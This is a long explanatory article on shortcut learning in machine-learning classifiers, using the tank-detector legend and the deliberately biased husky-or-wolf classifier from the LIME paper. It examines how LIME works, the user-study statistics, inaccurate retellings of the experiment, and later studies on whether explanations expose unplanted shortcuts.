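# The husky-or-wolf classifier and the tank-detector legend: what two stories about machine-learning shortcuts show

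## What do the two stories say, and what is a shortcut?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. In machine learning, the program derives its rule for doing this from examples that people have labelled, rather than following a rule written by hand. The rule may give right answers by relying on a cue unconnected with what the labels mean. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, and teachers of the subject have two favourite stories about it, one involving huskies and wolves and the other tanks.

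In the usual version of the husky story, a team trains a classifier to tell photographs of huskies from photographs of wolves. It seems to do well; the course slides in Data Science in the Wild's *Explaining Models* (2019) give its accuracy as 90%. Then the team checks which parts of the pictures drive the output and finds that the classifier hardly uses the animals and mainly detects snow, which is in the wolf photographs but not the husky ones.

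In the tank story, an army wants to find camouflaged tanks with a neural network, a classifier built from many simple connected units with adjustable weights. Researchers take 100 photographs of woods with tanks and 100 without, train the network on half of them, and find that it classifies the other half without a mistake. The Pentagon then runs its own trial, and the network does no better than chance. It turns out that the researchers took every tank picture on a cloudy day and every empty picture on a sunny one. Eliezer Yudkowsky told the story in this form in *Magical Categories*, a 2008 essay on the dangers of AI, as did Neil Fraser earlier in *Neural Network Follies* (1998).

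The husky classifier existed, but its makers trained it badly to find out whether people could detect the flaw. The snow was a planted shortcut, one that experimenters put into the data deliberately. No one has found a source for the tank detector story. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never found one, Fraser conceded that his story "might be apocryphal", and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the tale, classes it as folklore. Some writers still tell it as fact. *The Future of Neural Networks* (2012) does so with the weather reversed, putting the tanks in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud.

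The husky-or-wolf story describes a deliberate demonstration, and the events in the tank-detector story may never have happened. But the mechanism in both stories is real, and simple arithmetic is enough to check it.

### Training and testing

A classifier learns from a set of labelled examples called its training set. Training adjusts the classifier's weights until its outputs match the labels, or nearly match them. A match does not prove much, because a classifier with enough weights can store the training examples one by one. Yudkowsky describes this as 100 special cases: photo 1 positive, photo 2 negative, and so on. Practitioners therefore hold back some examples, usually chosen at random, and test the classifier on those. This held-out set comes from the same collection as the training set but is not used in training.

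A good score on held-out data does not guarantee that a model will work on other data. Wang (2025), in a lecture at the University of California San Diego, told students that machine learning is only "guaranteed to work" when the training data and the later data come from the same distribution, meaning that the same process generates both. A random split ensures this for the held-out set, but not for any other data.

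A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is not what the label means, so it fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) applies the word to the decision rule rather than the cue, and defines it as a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Snow and cloud are background shortcuts because they are part of the scene around the object. The paper lists "tank legend" among the many names for this problem, along with "Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to its questioners' faces.

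### Two hundred photographs

In the tank story, all 100 photographs with tanks are cloudy and all 100 without are sunny, and half of each group goes into the training set. If cloudy pictures are always darker than sunny ones, a rule that measures only average brightness and outputs "tank" for dark pictures is right on all 100 training pictures. It is also right on all 100 held-out pictures, since the 50 with tanks are dark and the 50 without are bright.

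Then somebody takes 100 new photographs in which weather and tanks are unrelated: 25 each of tanks under cloud, tanks in sunshine, empty woods under cloud and empty woods in sunshine. The rule gets the cloudy tanks and the sunny woods right and everything else wrong, so it scores 50%.

Let *r* be the fraction of photographs in a set for which the cue agrees with the label, meaning that the picture is dark and has a tank or is bright and has none. The brightness rule is right on exactly those photographs, so its accuracy is *r*. In both halves of the original collection *r* is 1, and in the new set it is 0.5. If most of the tanks stood in sunshine and most of the empty woods under cloud, *r* might be 0.2, and the rule would then score 20%, much worse than guessing.

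The figure of 50% holds only if half the new photographs show tanks or half show cloud. If a share *p* of the pictures shows tanks and an unrelated share *q* shows cloud, the detector labels a share *r* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) correctly. With tanks in 10% of the pictures and cloud in 30%, *r* is 0.03 + 0.63, or 66%. The detector still has no skill at finding tanks, because it outputs "tank" for 30% of the pictures with tanks and 30% of those without, but someone who saw only the score might credit it with a little.

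No random split of the original 200 photographs can reveal the problem. Since *r* is 1 in the whole collection, it is 1 in every subset, so every new split would give a perfect score. Much the same is true of a less extreme collection. If cloud went with tanks, and sunshine with empty woods, in 180 of the 200 pictures, *r* would be 0.9 overall and typically within about two percentage points of that in a random half, so both halves would contain the same coincidence. But the brightness rule would now get at most about 90% of the pictures right, so a classifier that got every held-out picture right would have to be using something besides brightness.

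The held-out test is still useful for catching memorisation. A network that had merely stored its 100 training pictures would have to guess at the other 100, and the chance of guessing them all correctly is less than one in 10<sup>30</sup>. The researchers in Fraser's version are therefore right to conclude, from a perfect score on the photographs they kept in the vault, that the network has learned something general, though they are wrong about what it is.

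| Rule | Training set | Held-out set | New photographs, weather unrelated to tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored list of training pictures, guesses elsewhere | 100% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Brightness | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Shape of a tank (idealised) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Geirhos and colleagues draw the same distinctions in general terms, between overfitting, shortcut and intended features. A reader can identify the stored list from the held-out column alone, but needs the last column to tell brightness from shape.

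They also built a small example with drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at top right or bottom left, and the moons at top left or bottom right. A three-layer network easily classified new images that followed this pattern, but did no better than random guessing once position no longer matched shape, because it had learned position. At least three rules fit the training images: shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). Nothing in the images marks any of these as the intended rule. Most people would choose shape because of a preference they already have.

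A test set can expose a shortcut only if it includes examples in which the cue doesn't match the label as it did in training. New photographs may not do this. If the tanks were again photographed on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny ones, the new collection would also have *r* = 1, and the brightness rule would pass again. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robot-control models that follow instructions in language, keeps the training pairings of visual cue and task in its ordinary tests and crosses them in its out-of-distribution tests. For the tank detector, crossing would mean testing on tanks in sunshine and empty woods under cloud, neither of which the original collection contains. The paper also reports how often the model attempts the task that goes with the cue instead of the task in the instruction.

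That extra count is useful because an average can hide a pattern. In Fraser's telling, the results on the Pentagon's new pictures were "completely random", and for a long time nobody could work out why. A brightness rule would score 50% on a balanced set, but its errors would follow the weather. It would be right on every picture of a tank under cloud and every picture of empty woods in sun, and wrong on all the others. Sorting the mistakes by weather would quickly have revealed the cause.

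An easier check, which needs no new photographs, is to give a classifier only the cue one suspects and see how well it does. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake-news dataset, includes a probe of this kind that uses only metadata, and treats success on such probes as a sign that the benchmark, rather than the model, deserves scrutiny. On the tank pictures, a rule based only on brightness would have scored 100%. The researchers would then have known that their held-out test could not distinguish a classifier that detected tanks from one that only measured brightness, though not which of the two they had.

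### Dataset bias, overfitting and distribution shift

Tellers of the tank story tend to run these three ideas together, and the 200 photographs help to pull them apart.

Dataset bias is a regularity in the data that comes from how people gathered it and does not hold where the classifier will be used. In the tank story, the link between tanks and cloud was in the photographs before training began. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, separates links that sampling introduces from links that exist in the world. The tank link came from sampling, since only the photographers' timetable connected tanks with cloud. Waterbirds, the survey's own example, do appear against water more often than landbirds, so even a carefully collected dataset would contain that correlation. The link between wolves and snow is probably a mixture of the two, although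 hand selection made it complete in the husky experiment. The survey adds that which features count as relevant depends on the task, so cloud would be a proper cue for a weather detector.

A classifier overfits when it fits the peculiarities of its particular training examples, so its accuracy already falls on held-out ones. Unlike the brightness rule, the stored list overfits. More data of the same kind is a standard remedy for overfitting but does not remedy bias. Ten thousand more pictures from the same cloudy day and the same sunny day would make a stored list much harder to keep but would leave *r* at 1. Geirhos and colleagues likewise point out that, in large modern datasets, opportunities for shortcuts do not disappear as the number of examples grows.

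Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it later receives. *Large Learning Rates Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguishes shifts by what changes. The share of each label may change, as when tanks become rarer, and the brightness rule still works if the remaining tanks still appear with cloud. Or the images with a given label may change. In the example, the probability of cloud given a tank drops from 1 to one half, though the tanks themselves look the same. This kind of shift makes a shortcut fail. Shift can also cause errors where there is no shortcut. A classifier that properly learned the outlines of the old tanks may miss a tank with a new outline.

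In the usual telling, then, dataset bias made the shortcut available and distribution shift turned it into errors. Overfitting has no part in it.

Formal definitions differ on whether the cloud in the tank story is a spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if, during training but not in deployment, it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks. If every tank is plainly visible, its shape is enough to determine the label and the cloud adds no information, so the cloud is not spurious by this definition. It becomes spurious if the camouflage is good enough to leave some doubt. *Navigating Shortcuts* counts any correlation between an irrelevant feature and the label as spurious, even a perfect one, and this wider definition suits both stories better.

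The confusion over terms also appears in the tank story. In Andrew Ilachinski's *Cellular Automata* (2001), which *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes, the network learns all its training images but does no better than chance on images from outside the training set, and Ilachinski blames clouds and shadow. He doesn't mention where those other images came from, and the diagnosis depends on their source. If they came from the same database, a network that had learned to measure the light would have done well on them, so a network that failed had overfitted. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* objects to several retellings on this ground, because failure on held-out pictures points to overfitting, whereas failure on pictures from another photographer or field exercise points to dataset bias. The cloudy sky can therefore explain the Pentagon's bad result only if the network had first passed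 the researchers' own test on held-out pictures.

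## What did the husky and wolf experiment do, and how has it been retold?

The husky classifier comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a paper whose main subject is LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME is a procedure that marks which parts of an input influenced a classifier's output. The researchers tried it on product reviews, newsgroup messages and photographs, and the huskies and wolves appear in a short section near the end. In that experiment, they wanted to know whether people would notice that a classifier was bad, and whether more of them would notice after LIME showed which parts of each picture had influenced the classifier's output.

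### Building a bad classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues chose 20 photographs by hand as the training set. All the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did, so the presence of snow matched the label in every picture, as the cue did in the tank story. They write that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally".

The classifier combined Inception, a neural network that Google had already trained to recognise objects in photographs, with a logistic regression. Inception's early layers respond to local colours, edges and textures, and its later layers to larger and more complex parts. The classifier used the output of the first max-pooling layer, an early layer that keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood of the picture. The logistic regression multiplied each of these responses by a weight, added up the products and converted the sum into a probability.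 Only the regression was trained on the 20 photographs. It learned to use the features from Inception that respond to snow, whereas many retellings say that a neural network learned to detect snow.

The paper gives no reason for stopping at such an early layer. The choice probably made the snow rule easier to learn, because colour and texture features capture a large, bright, even area of snow much more readily than the shape of a muzzle. The small training set also helped. The layer outputs far more than 20 numbers per picture, so many different weightings would separate the 20 training pictures perfectly, and nothing in the data favours the ones that depend on the animal.

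The authors then ran the classifier on 60 more photographs. It predicted "wolf" when the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's appearance or pose. This is the main evidence that the classifier used snow, and it doesn't depend on LIME, because the authors could infer the rule from the classifier's outputs. They don't report how many of the 60 pictures the classifier got right, or how many, if any, broke the rule.

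Their remark about light backgrounds usually gets too little attention. If a pale floor or a sandy path would also produce "wolf", the classifier may have been measuring brightness in the lower part of the picture rather than detecting snow. It would then closely resemble the brightness rule in the tank story.

### How LIME produces an explanation

LIME treats the classifier as a black box. It submits inputs and records outputs, and makes no use of what happens in between, which is why it works on any classifier (the "model-agnostic" in the name). To explain why a classifier gave "wolf" for one particular photograph, it goes through these steps:

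1. It cuts the photograph into patches of adjoining, similar pixels, called superpixels.
2. It makes many altered copies of the photograph by greying out patches at random. For each copy it first draws at random how many patches to keep, and then which ones.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "wolf".
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
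5. It fits a simple linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which patches are visible, and that may use only a few patches. The patches with large positive weights in this model are the explanation. On the screen they stay visible, and everything else turns grey.

The third step can produce surprising probabilities. In Singh's talk slides, *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, Inception gives one picture a 0.21 probability of showing a Labrador. It gives three altered copies probabilities of 0.92, 0.001 and 0.34. Hiding certain parts of a picture can therefore greatly raise the classifier's confidence, and LIME uses such differences to work out which patches support a class.

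Some notation makes the last two steps exact. Let *x* be the original photograph and *z* an altered copy. A list *z*′ of ones and zeros records which patches are visible in the copy (1) and which are grey (0). The weight of a copy is

Π<sub>*x*</sub>(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

where *D* is a distance between the two pictures and σ sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues use the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. Squared distances over separate patches add up, so the weights multiply. If greying out one patch cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, greying out two patches that differ equally from grey cuts it to a sixteenth.

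Now let *f*(*z*) be the classifier's output for the copy, and let *g*(*z*′) = *w* · *z*′ be the linear model, which simply adds up the weights *w* of the visible patches. The error of the linear model is the weighted sum of squared differences over all copies:

*L*(*f*, *g*, Π<sub>*x*</sub>) = Σ Π<sub>*x*</sub>(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

The explanation ξ(*x*) is the model that minimises this error plus a penalty Ω for complexity:

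ξ(*x*) = argmin<sub>*g*</sub> [ *L*(*f*, *g*, Π<sub>*x*</sub>) + Ω(*g*) ]

In the paper's experiments, the penalty is zero if the model uses at most *K* patches and infinite if it uses more. This hard limit reflects the view that people can't make sense of an explanation with hundreds of parts. Finding the best set of *K* patches would take too long, so LIME picks the set with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes the less useful weights to zero. It then fits the weights of the chosen patches by least squares.

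Suppose a picture has three patches, the animal, the snow and some trees, and a classifier outputs 0.9 for "wolf" if the snow is visible and 0 if it isn't. A linear model with weight 0.9 on the snow and 0 on the other two patches reproduces every output exactly. LIME would therefore highlight only the snow, even if the animal were clearly a wolf.

LIME's linear model fits less well when two patches do the same job. For example, a picture might consist of two equal patches of snow, with the classifier outputting 0.9 if either is visible. No pair of weights can give 0.9 for each patch alone and also add up to 0.9 for both. If all copies count equally, the best compromise is a weight of 0.6 on each patch, which predicts 1.2 for the whole picture, an impossible probability. If a copy with one grey patch counts only a quarter as much as the original, the best weights are 0.5 each, and the prediction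 drops to 1.0. That is closer to the classifier's 0.9 for the whole picture, but the fit to the copies is worse. LIME is called "local" because its linear model only has to be right near one picture and may be quite wrong about the classifier elsewhere.

The same procedure works on text, with words in place of patches. Ribeiro's blog post on the method, *LIME* (2016), applies it to a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier gave one message a 0.57 probability of "Atheism", and LIME put weights of 0.14 and 0.12 on "Host" and "NNTP", two words from the message's header. Removing both words should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the post reports that the actual result was close. Anyone with access to the classifier can check an explanation this way.

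Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's explanations on text classifiers simple enough that they knew which words counted, at most ten for any text. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. The researchers report no such test for images, but they knew the husky classifier's rule from its predictions on the 60 photographs, and the explanation they print agrees with it.

Snow also suits LIME well, because it fills some patches of a picture and is absent from others. The cloudy sky of the tank story would be a harder case. Suppose a detector's output for "tank" rises steadily as the whole picture gets darker. Greying out a dark patch makes the picture brighter and lowers the output, so LIME would give its largest positive weights to large, dark patches. If the tank were the darkest thing in the photograph, LIME would highlight it, and anyone reading the explanation would conclude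 that the detector worked.

### The 27 subjects

The subjects were graduate students and professors who worked in machine learning or in fields that apply it, such as computer vision. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted people who already knew what a spurious correlation was. They showed each subject ten of the classifier's predictions, without explanations. Eight were right. In the other two, the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The subjects were then asked whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the two animals apart. After that they saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations and were asked the same things again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each subject had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

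| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 (37%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 (44%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |

The left-hand column is as informative as the right-hand one, which people usually cite. Before seeing any explanations, 17 of the 27 subjects distrusted the classifier and 12 had thought of snow as a possible cue. The classifier's output matched the presence or absence of snow in all ten pictures they saw but matched the animal in only eight, so anyone who looked closely at the two mistakes could work out the rule. Sorting errors by a suspected cue would have exposed the tank detector, and almost half the subjects seem to have done something like it unprompted.

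Some of the early distrust may have been ordinary caution. Only 10 of the 27 subjects trusted the classifier at first, which the authors call a rather low number and attribute to the small number of examples. Even if the ten pictures had been a random sample, eight right answers would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 44% and 97% (an exact 95% confidence interval), and a sensible person might withhold trust for that reason alone. At least five subjects must have had some reason other than snow, since 17 distrusted the classifier and only 12 mentioned snow.

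After the explanations, 25 of the 27 subjects named snow and 3 still trusted the classifier. At least one subject therefore recognised that the classifier might be using snow and trusted it anyway, an overlap the paper doesn't discuss. Someone who expects to meet wolves mainly in snow, and huskies mainly in towns, could reasonably think that such a classifier would do well enough.

### How strong is the evidence?

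The experiment had no control group. Every subject saw the same ten pictures first without explanations and then with them, so the second set of answers reflects both the explanations and a second look. Subjects could also take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer had missed something. A control group would have seen the pictures again without explanations, or with patches highlighted at random, and the difference between the groups would have measured LIME's contribution. The rise from 12 to 25 is an upper estimate of that contribution if a second look alone would have helped some people and misled none.

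The paper doesn't include a significance test either, but its totals put bounds on the result of one. The standard test for before-and-after answers from the same people is McNemar's, which leaves out everyone who gave the same answer twice and checks whether the rest changed their minds equally often in both directions. Trust fell from 10 to 3, so seven more people stopped trusting the classifier than started. If nobody started, the probability that all seven people who changed their minds would do so in the same direction by chance is 2 × (1/2)<sup>7</sup>, or about 0.016. But up to three people may have started to trust it, in which case up to ten stopped. The paper doesn't report which happened, so the following table, newly calculated from its totals, covers every possibility.

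| Answer | Changed in the reported direction | Changed the other way | Exact two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Trust | 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| Trust | 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| Trust | 10 | 3 | 0.092 |
| Snow | 13 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Snow | 14 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| Snow | 15 | 2 | 0.0023 |

The result for snow is solid in every row. The *p*-value for trust falls above or below the usual 0.05 threshold depending on numbers the paper doesn't report. The first rows are more plausible, because it is hard to see why anyone would start trusting a wolf detector after learning that it responds to snow. Still, a small *p* only makes it unlikely that the subjects changed their answers at random. It doesn't show whether they changed them because of the explanations or because they looked a second time.

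The husky experiment tested only a bad classifier, so trusting it less was the right response. But a method that made people suspicious of every classifier would have produced the same drop from 10 to 3 in the number of people who trusted the classifier. The experiment therefore can't show that explanations help people tell good classifiers from bad ones.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to showing that. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers on the newsgroup messages, one on the raw text and one on a version from which they had removed many headers, names and other words that would not carry over to new text. The first classified 94.0% of held-out messages correctly and the second 88.6%. On web pages about the same two subjects, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then saw explanations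 from both classifiers side by side and had to pick the one that would do better in the real world. 89% chose correctly, according to *'Why Should I Trust You?'*, the slides for a talk on the paper (Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin, 2016). The workers weren't experts, and nobody had planted the headers in the newsgroups. But this experiment had no group without explanations either, so the comparison is with guessing, or with trusting the held-out score, which leads to the wrong choice.

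Singh later described a study that included the missing comparison, in a July 2017 talk reported by UCI Applied Innovation, part of the University of California, Irvine, where he had moved by then. People who had to predict a model's output on new data were right about 60% of the time without explanations and over 90% of the time with them, and explanations cut the time they needed from twelve seconds to between four and six. That is good evidence that explanations help people predict what a model will do, but finding a shortcut is a different task. Other researchers have since tested the harder question of whether explanations reveal shortcuts when nobody knows in advance what to look for. In *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University, van Busschbach (2023) set out to reproduce an experiment from the original paper with a classifier trained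 on biased images.

### The authors' own retellings

Anyone who reads the paper learns that the flaw was deliberate. Most people hear the story elsewhere, where this fact tends to be left out. A handful of retellings can't show how common the omission is, but they show how early it began and what often accompanies it.

The husky was not the authors' first choice of example. Ribeiro's April 2016 post, *LIME*, leaves it out and warns instead about a newsgroups classifier that reached 92.4% on the test set with the help of header words. "Posting", for instance, appeared in 21.6% of the training messages but in only two of those on Christianity. Although harder to illustrate, this is arguably a better example of the danger than the husky, because the shortcut was already in a dataset that many researchers had used in earnest.

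By November 2016, Singh and colleagues were presenting the experiment in talks. Their slides include the results for the 27 subjects under the heading "Did ML experts notice it?" The heading implies that there was something to notice, but the text of the slides doesn't mention that the researchers had put it there deliberately. The speaker may have explained this aloud.

Singh's other slides go further towards the popular version. The audience sees a model sort pictures into wolves and huskies, with the question of whether to adopt the animal, and then the verdict "Only 1 mistake!" Some slides later, they read "We've built a great snow detector…" This puts them in the position of the experiment's 27 subjects, and the surprise works only if they don't know beforehand that the classifier is bad. It is a good way to teach, but the text of the slides doesn't mention that the classifier was made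 bad on purpose, so a student who works from them would naturally take the snow for an accident. The number of mistakes is also different. The subjects in the experiment saw two mistakes in ten pictures, and the paper reports no overall accuracy that might justify a better impression. One mistake in ten would give the 90% accuracy that appears in the Data Science in the Wild slides, though that may be a coincidence.

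UCI Applied Innovation's report on Singh's 2017 talk says that one of his students made a wolf and dog classifier in a few hours that "seemed to work—at first", and that Singh then showed it had only learned to recognise snow. The report leaves out that the flaw was deliberate, and it doesn't mention the experiment's 27 subjects. The only people it describes evaluating anything are Mechanical Turk workers, who took no part in the husky experiment. UCI's *Husky or wolf?* (2017), a notice that the computer science department published on 24 August, shortens the story further, ending at "at first" with a link to the full report. The phrase fits the subjects of the original experiment, more than a third of whom initially trusted the classifier, but not the people who built it, since they had arranged the snow before training began.

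Guestrin's *AI Ethics* (2022), the slides for a lecture in Stanford's machine learning course, recasts the experiment as a lesson about test accuracy. The section is titled "A User Study on Test Accuracy", and its first step is "Train a neural network to predict wolf v. husky". After the explanations, the slides conclude that test accuracy may miss critical problems such as bad data and biases. The chart with the 27 subjects appears later in the lecture, so students do learn that the study involved people, but the text doesn't mention that the researchers chose the bad data themselves. The lesson about accuracy is true, but the husky experiment is weak support for it, because the paper gives no test accuracy for this classifier and snow caused both errors on the ten pictures that people saw. The newsgroup classifier in the same lecture is better support, with 94% accuracy on the old messages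 and 57% on newer text.

### Retellings by other people

The husky and tank stories had been told together by June 2017. In *Dogs, Wolves, Data Science, and Why Machines Must Learn Like Humans Do*, an interview on the website of the telecoms company VEON, the data scientist Evgeniy Nikolaychuk described a neural network that had learned that wolves stood on snow and dogs on grass, and an army's network that had learned to separate clouds from sun. He said both models had "erroneously tuned to the implicit bias" in the samples, and that this happens quite often. He thus presented both stories as examples of a common accident, although the husky experiment was a deliberate demonstration and the tank story is probably a legend. The grass is not in the paper either, which states only that the husky pictures had no snow in the background.

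*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* compares this version with the sentence in which the authors state their intent, and concludes that Nikolaychuk seems to have misremembered. He may have, but he names no source, and the authors' slides from the previous November already lacked the statement, so he could also have correctly remembered a secondhand account. The essay's author jokes that in 25 years students will hear of a network that ecologists once trained to count wolves.

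Two online textbooks repeat the snow example without describing the experiment. In the chapter *Importance of Interpretability* of an earlier edition of *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a widely used online book, Christoph Molnar presents the classifier as a thought experiment. He asks readers to consider a husky and wolf classifier that mistakes some huskies for wolves, and says that with the right methods they "would find" that the snow was to blame. He doesn't claim that anyone did this, so the passage isn't false, but readers can't learn from it that the classifier existed or why it was built. An online book from LMU Munich has a very similar passage in its *Introduction*, including the remark that using snow might make sense in the training data. It adds a reference to the paper and changes "would find" to "we find". These changes make the thought experiment look like a report of a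 debugging session, and the passage doesn't mention that the flaw was intentional.

The current edition of Molnar's book now presents the case as fact, with a citation. The *Introduction* lists the wolf and dog classifier among the "Clever Hans" predictors, next to a whale detector that learned from artifacts in audio files and an image classifier that used text printed on the pictures. Molnar writes that in all these examples the flaws didn't lower performance on the test set. For the husky classifier this is wrong, or at least unsupported by the paper. The ten pictures that the subjects saw were test pictures, and the classifier got two of them wrong because of the snow. Molnar's version gives the husky story a detail from the tank story, in which the detector still scores perfectly on held-out pictures.

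Ansgar Koene makes the same substitution in an interview with Leavy about AI ethics and regulation in *Ethics, Regulation and Explainable AI*. He calls dogs and wolves "the classic example" of a system that uses something other than the object in the foreground. He says the system identified images with snow, which "incidentally" also had the wolves in them. He doesn't give a source or mention the experiment's intent, and "incidentally" is the opposite of what happened, because the researchers chose the pictures so that snow and wolves would appear together.

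One retelling correctly reports that the bias was intentional but still wrongly uses the case as an example of accidental bias. TAILOR's *Explainable AI*, an entry in the handbook of a European project on trustworthy AI, follows the paper closely, giving the 20 training pictures and the 60 further ones, mentioning the selection by hand, and stating that "this choice was intentional because it was part of a social experiment". Yet the entry opens its discussion by warning that systematic bias in data collection can lead people to make wrong decisions inadvertently, and presents the husky as one of the most famous examples. It then turns to COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. As evidence about accidental bias, a demonstration with 20 photographs is not remotely equal to a system that has affected people's lives.

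*Chihuahua or Muffin?*, a blog post by the software vendor Aveni, departs furthest from the paper. It introduces the case as something that has happened "in real life, in far more serious settings". It dates the paper to 2017 instead of 2016, and says that the model was highly accurate at first and that the researchers found "something odd" when they looked more closely. It also puts the snow behind the huskies, so that a wolf in snow is classified as a husky. The tank story has undergone the same kind of reversal, but the husky story can be checked against a paper. All the wolves in the paper's training set have snow behind them, and the researchers explain that they chose the pictures that way.

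## Do explanations reveal shortcuts that nobody planted?

Writers often cite the husky experiment as proof that explanation methods expose shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, count it among the demonstrations behind that belief, and point out that it conflicts with several studies in which practitioners and researchers struggled to find shortcuts with these methods. The results may differ partly because Ribeiro and colleagues had planted the snow, so they knew what a correct explanation would look like. Someone checking a new classifier doesn't know whether it has a flaw, or what that flaw would be.

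### The Utrecht re-implementation

For the Utrecht thesis, van Busschbach collected 15 photographs of each animal from Google Images, with snow in the lower half of every wolf picture and of no husky picture, and used ten of each for training and five for testing. The classifier was a logistic regression on the raw colour values of the pixels, rather than on features from a network like Inception. It got 7 of the 10 test pictures right. The test pictures had the same bias as the training pictures, so a rule based only on snow would have got all ten right. The classifier must therefore also have picked up peculiarities of its 20 training pictures.

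Van Busschbach then ran a new implementation of LIME on three pictures. For a wolf in snow, it highlighted mostly snow. It also highlighted the wolf's brown leg, probably because most of the training wolves had a brown patch in about the same place. For a husky in snow, which the classifier labelled a wolf, it again highlighted snow. For a husky without snow, it gave every patch a weight of zero, so the explanation was blank. Greying out patches never adds snow to a picture, so the classifier labelled every altered copy "husky", and the linear model had no differences to learn from.

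The re-implementation partly explains the blank result. It seems to fit the linear model to the classifier's labels, whereas LIME uses probabilities, which would probably have varied a little. The thesis also describes weighting each copy by its distance from the original, which, taken literally, gives the least similar copies the most weight, the reverse of LIME's rule. But an exact re-implementation of LIME would still have part of the problem. The classifier outputs "husky" because there is no snow, and a method that works by hiding parts of the image is poorly suited to showing that something is missing.

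The highlighted patches also moved when van Busschbach changed the random seed, the number of altered copies or the fill colour, although the snow stayed recognisable. Van Busschbach concludes that LIME exposed this bias but is unsuitable for subtler ones. Because van Busschbach had arranged the snow, the experiment confirms that LIME can show a shortcut to someone who expects it.

### People who had to work out the rule

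In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) added the control group that the original experiment lacked. They trained an early version of Inception on a similar set of huskies and wolves and analysed the answers of 242 online workers, each of whom saw at most one kind of explanation. In three sessions, the workers studied five pictures with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its output for seven new pictures, this time without explanations. One group never saw explanations. Another saw maps that marked the eye-catching parts of a picture, independently of the classifier. Asking people to predict the classifier's output is a stricter test than asking whether they trust it, because general suspicion doesn't help them predict it.

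The study's six methods did not include LIME. The most similar was Occlusion, which covers parts of a picture and records how the output changes. Most of the others start from the gradient, a measure of how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM applies the same idea to a late layer of the network, which gives a blurry map.

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, repeated the task with newer methods meant to show recurring visual concepts instead of important pixels. Their study had 465 participants across three tasks. They tested two existing methods, ACE and CRAFT, and their own, VisionLogic. For each picture, VisionLogic selects a few internal features that are enough to reproduce the classifier's output and uses maps such as Grad-CAM's to propose a region for each feature. It then blurs each region and keeps it only if the feature switches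 off.

| Study | Explanation | Mean accuracy in predicting the classifier | Relative to no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues | None | 61.6% | 1.00 |
| | Map unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 0.95 |
| | Saliency (plain gradient) | 65.6% | 1.06 |
| | Gradient × input | 65.7% | 1.06 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 1.15 |
| | SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 1.20 |
| | Occlusion | 74.9% | 1.22 |
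| | Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 1.34 |
| Geng and colleagues | None | 68.2% | 1.00 |
| | Map unrelated to the classifier | 63.0% | 0.92 |
| | ACE | 68.7% | 1.01 |
| | CRAFT | 60.5% | 0.89 |
| | VisionLogic | 85.3% | 1.25 |

In the earlier study, only people shown Grad-CAM, Occlusion or SmoothGrad beat the group without explanations by a statistically significant margin. In the later one, only people shown VisionLogic did. The unrelated maps gave people something extra to look at and didn't help them, which answers the objection that Ribeiro's subjects may have benefited only from a second look. Some explanations do help people discover a background shortcut, but the choice of method matters a great deal, and newer methods are not reliably better. Geng and colleagues were testing their own method and left out Grad-CAM, so their study can't show whether VisionLogic improves on it.

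The husky task also gave participants an advantage that a developer would lack. Colin and colleagues chose pictures so that the classifier misclassified half of them, which stopped people from scoring well by naming the animal. Because the classifier follows the background, many of the pictures would have shown huskies in snow or wolves without it. A developer who had never thought of snow would have no reason to collect such pictures.

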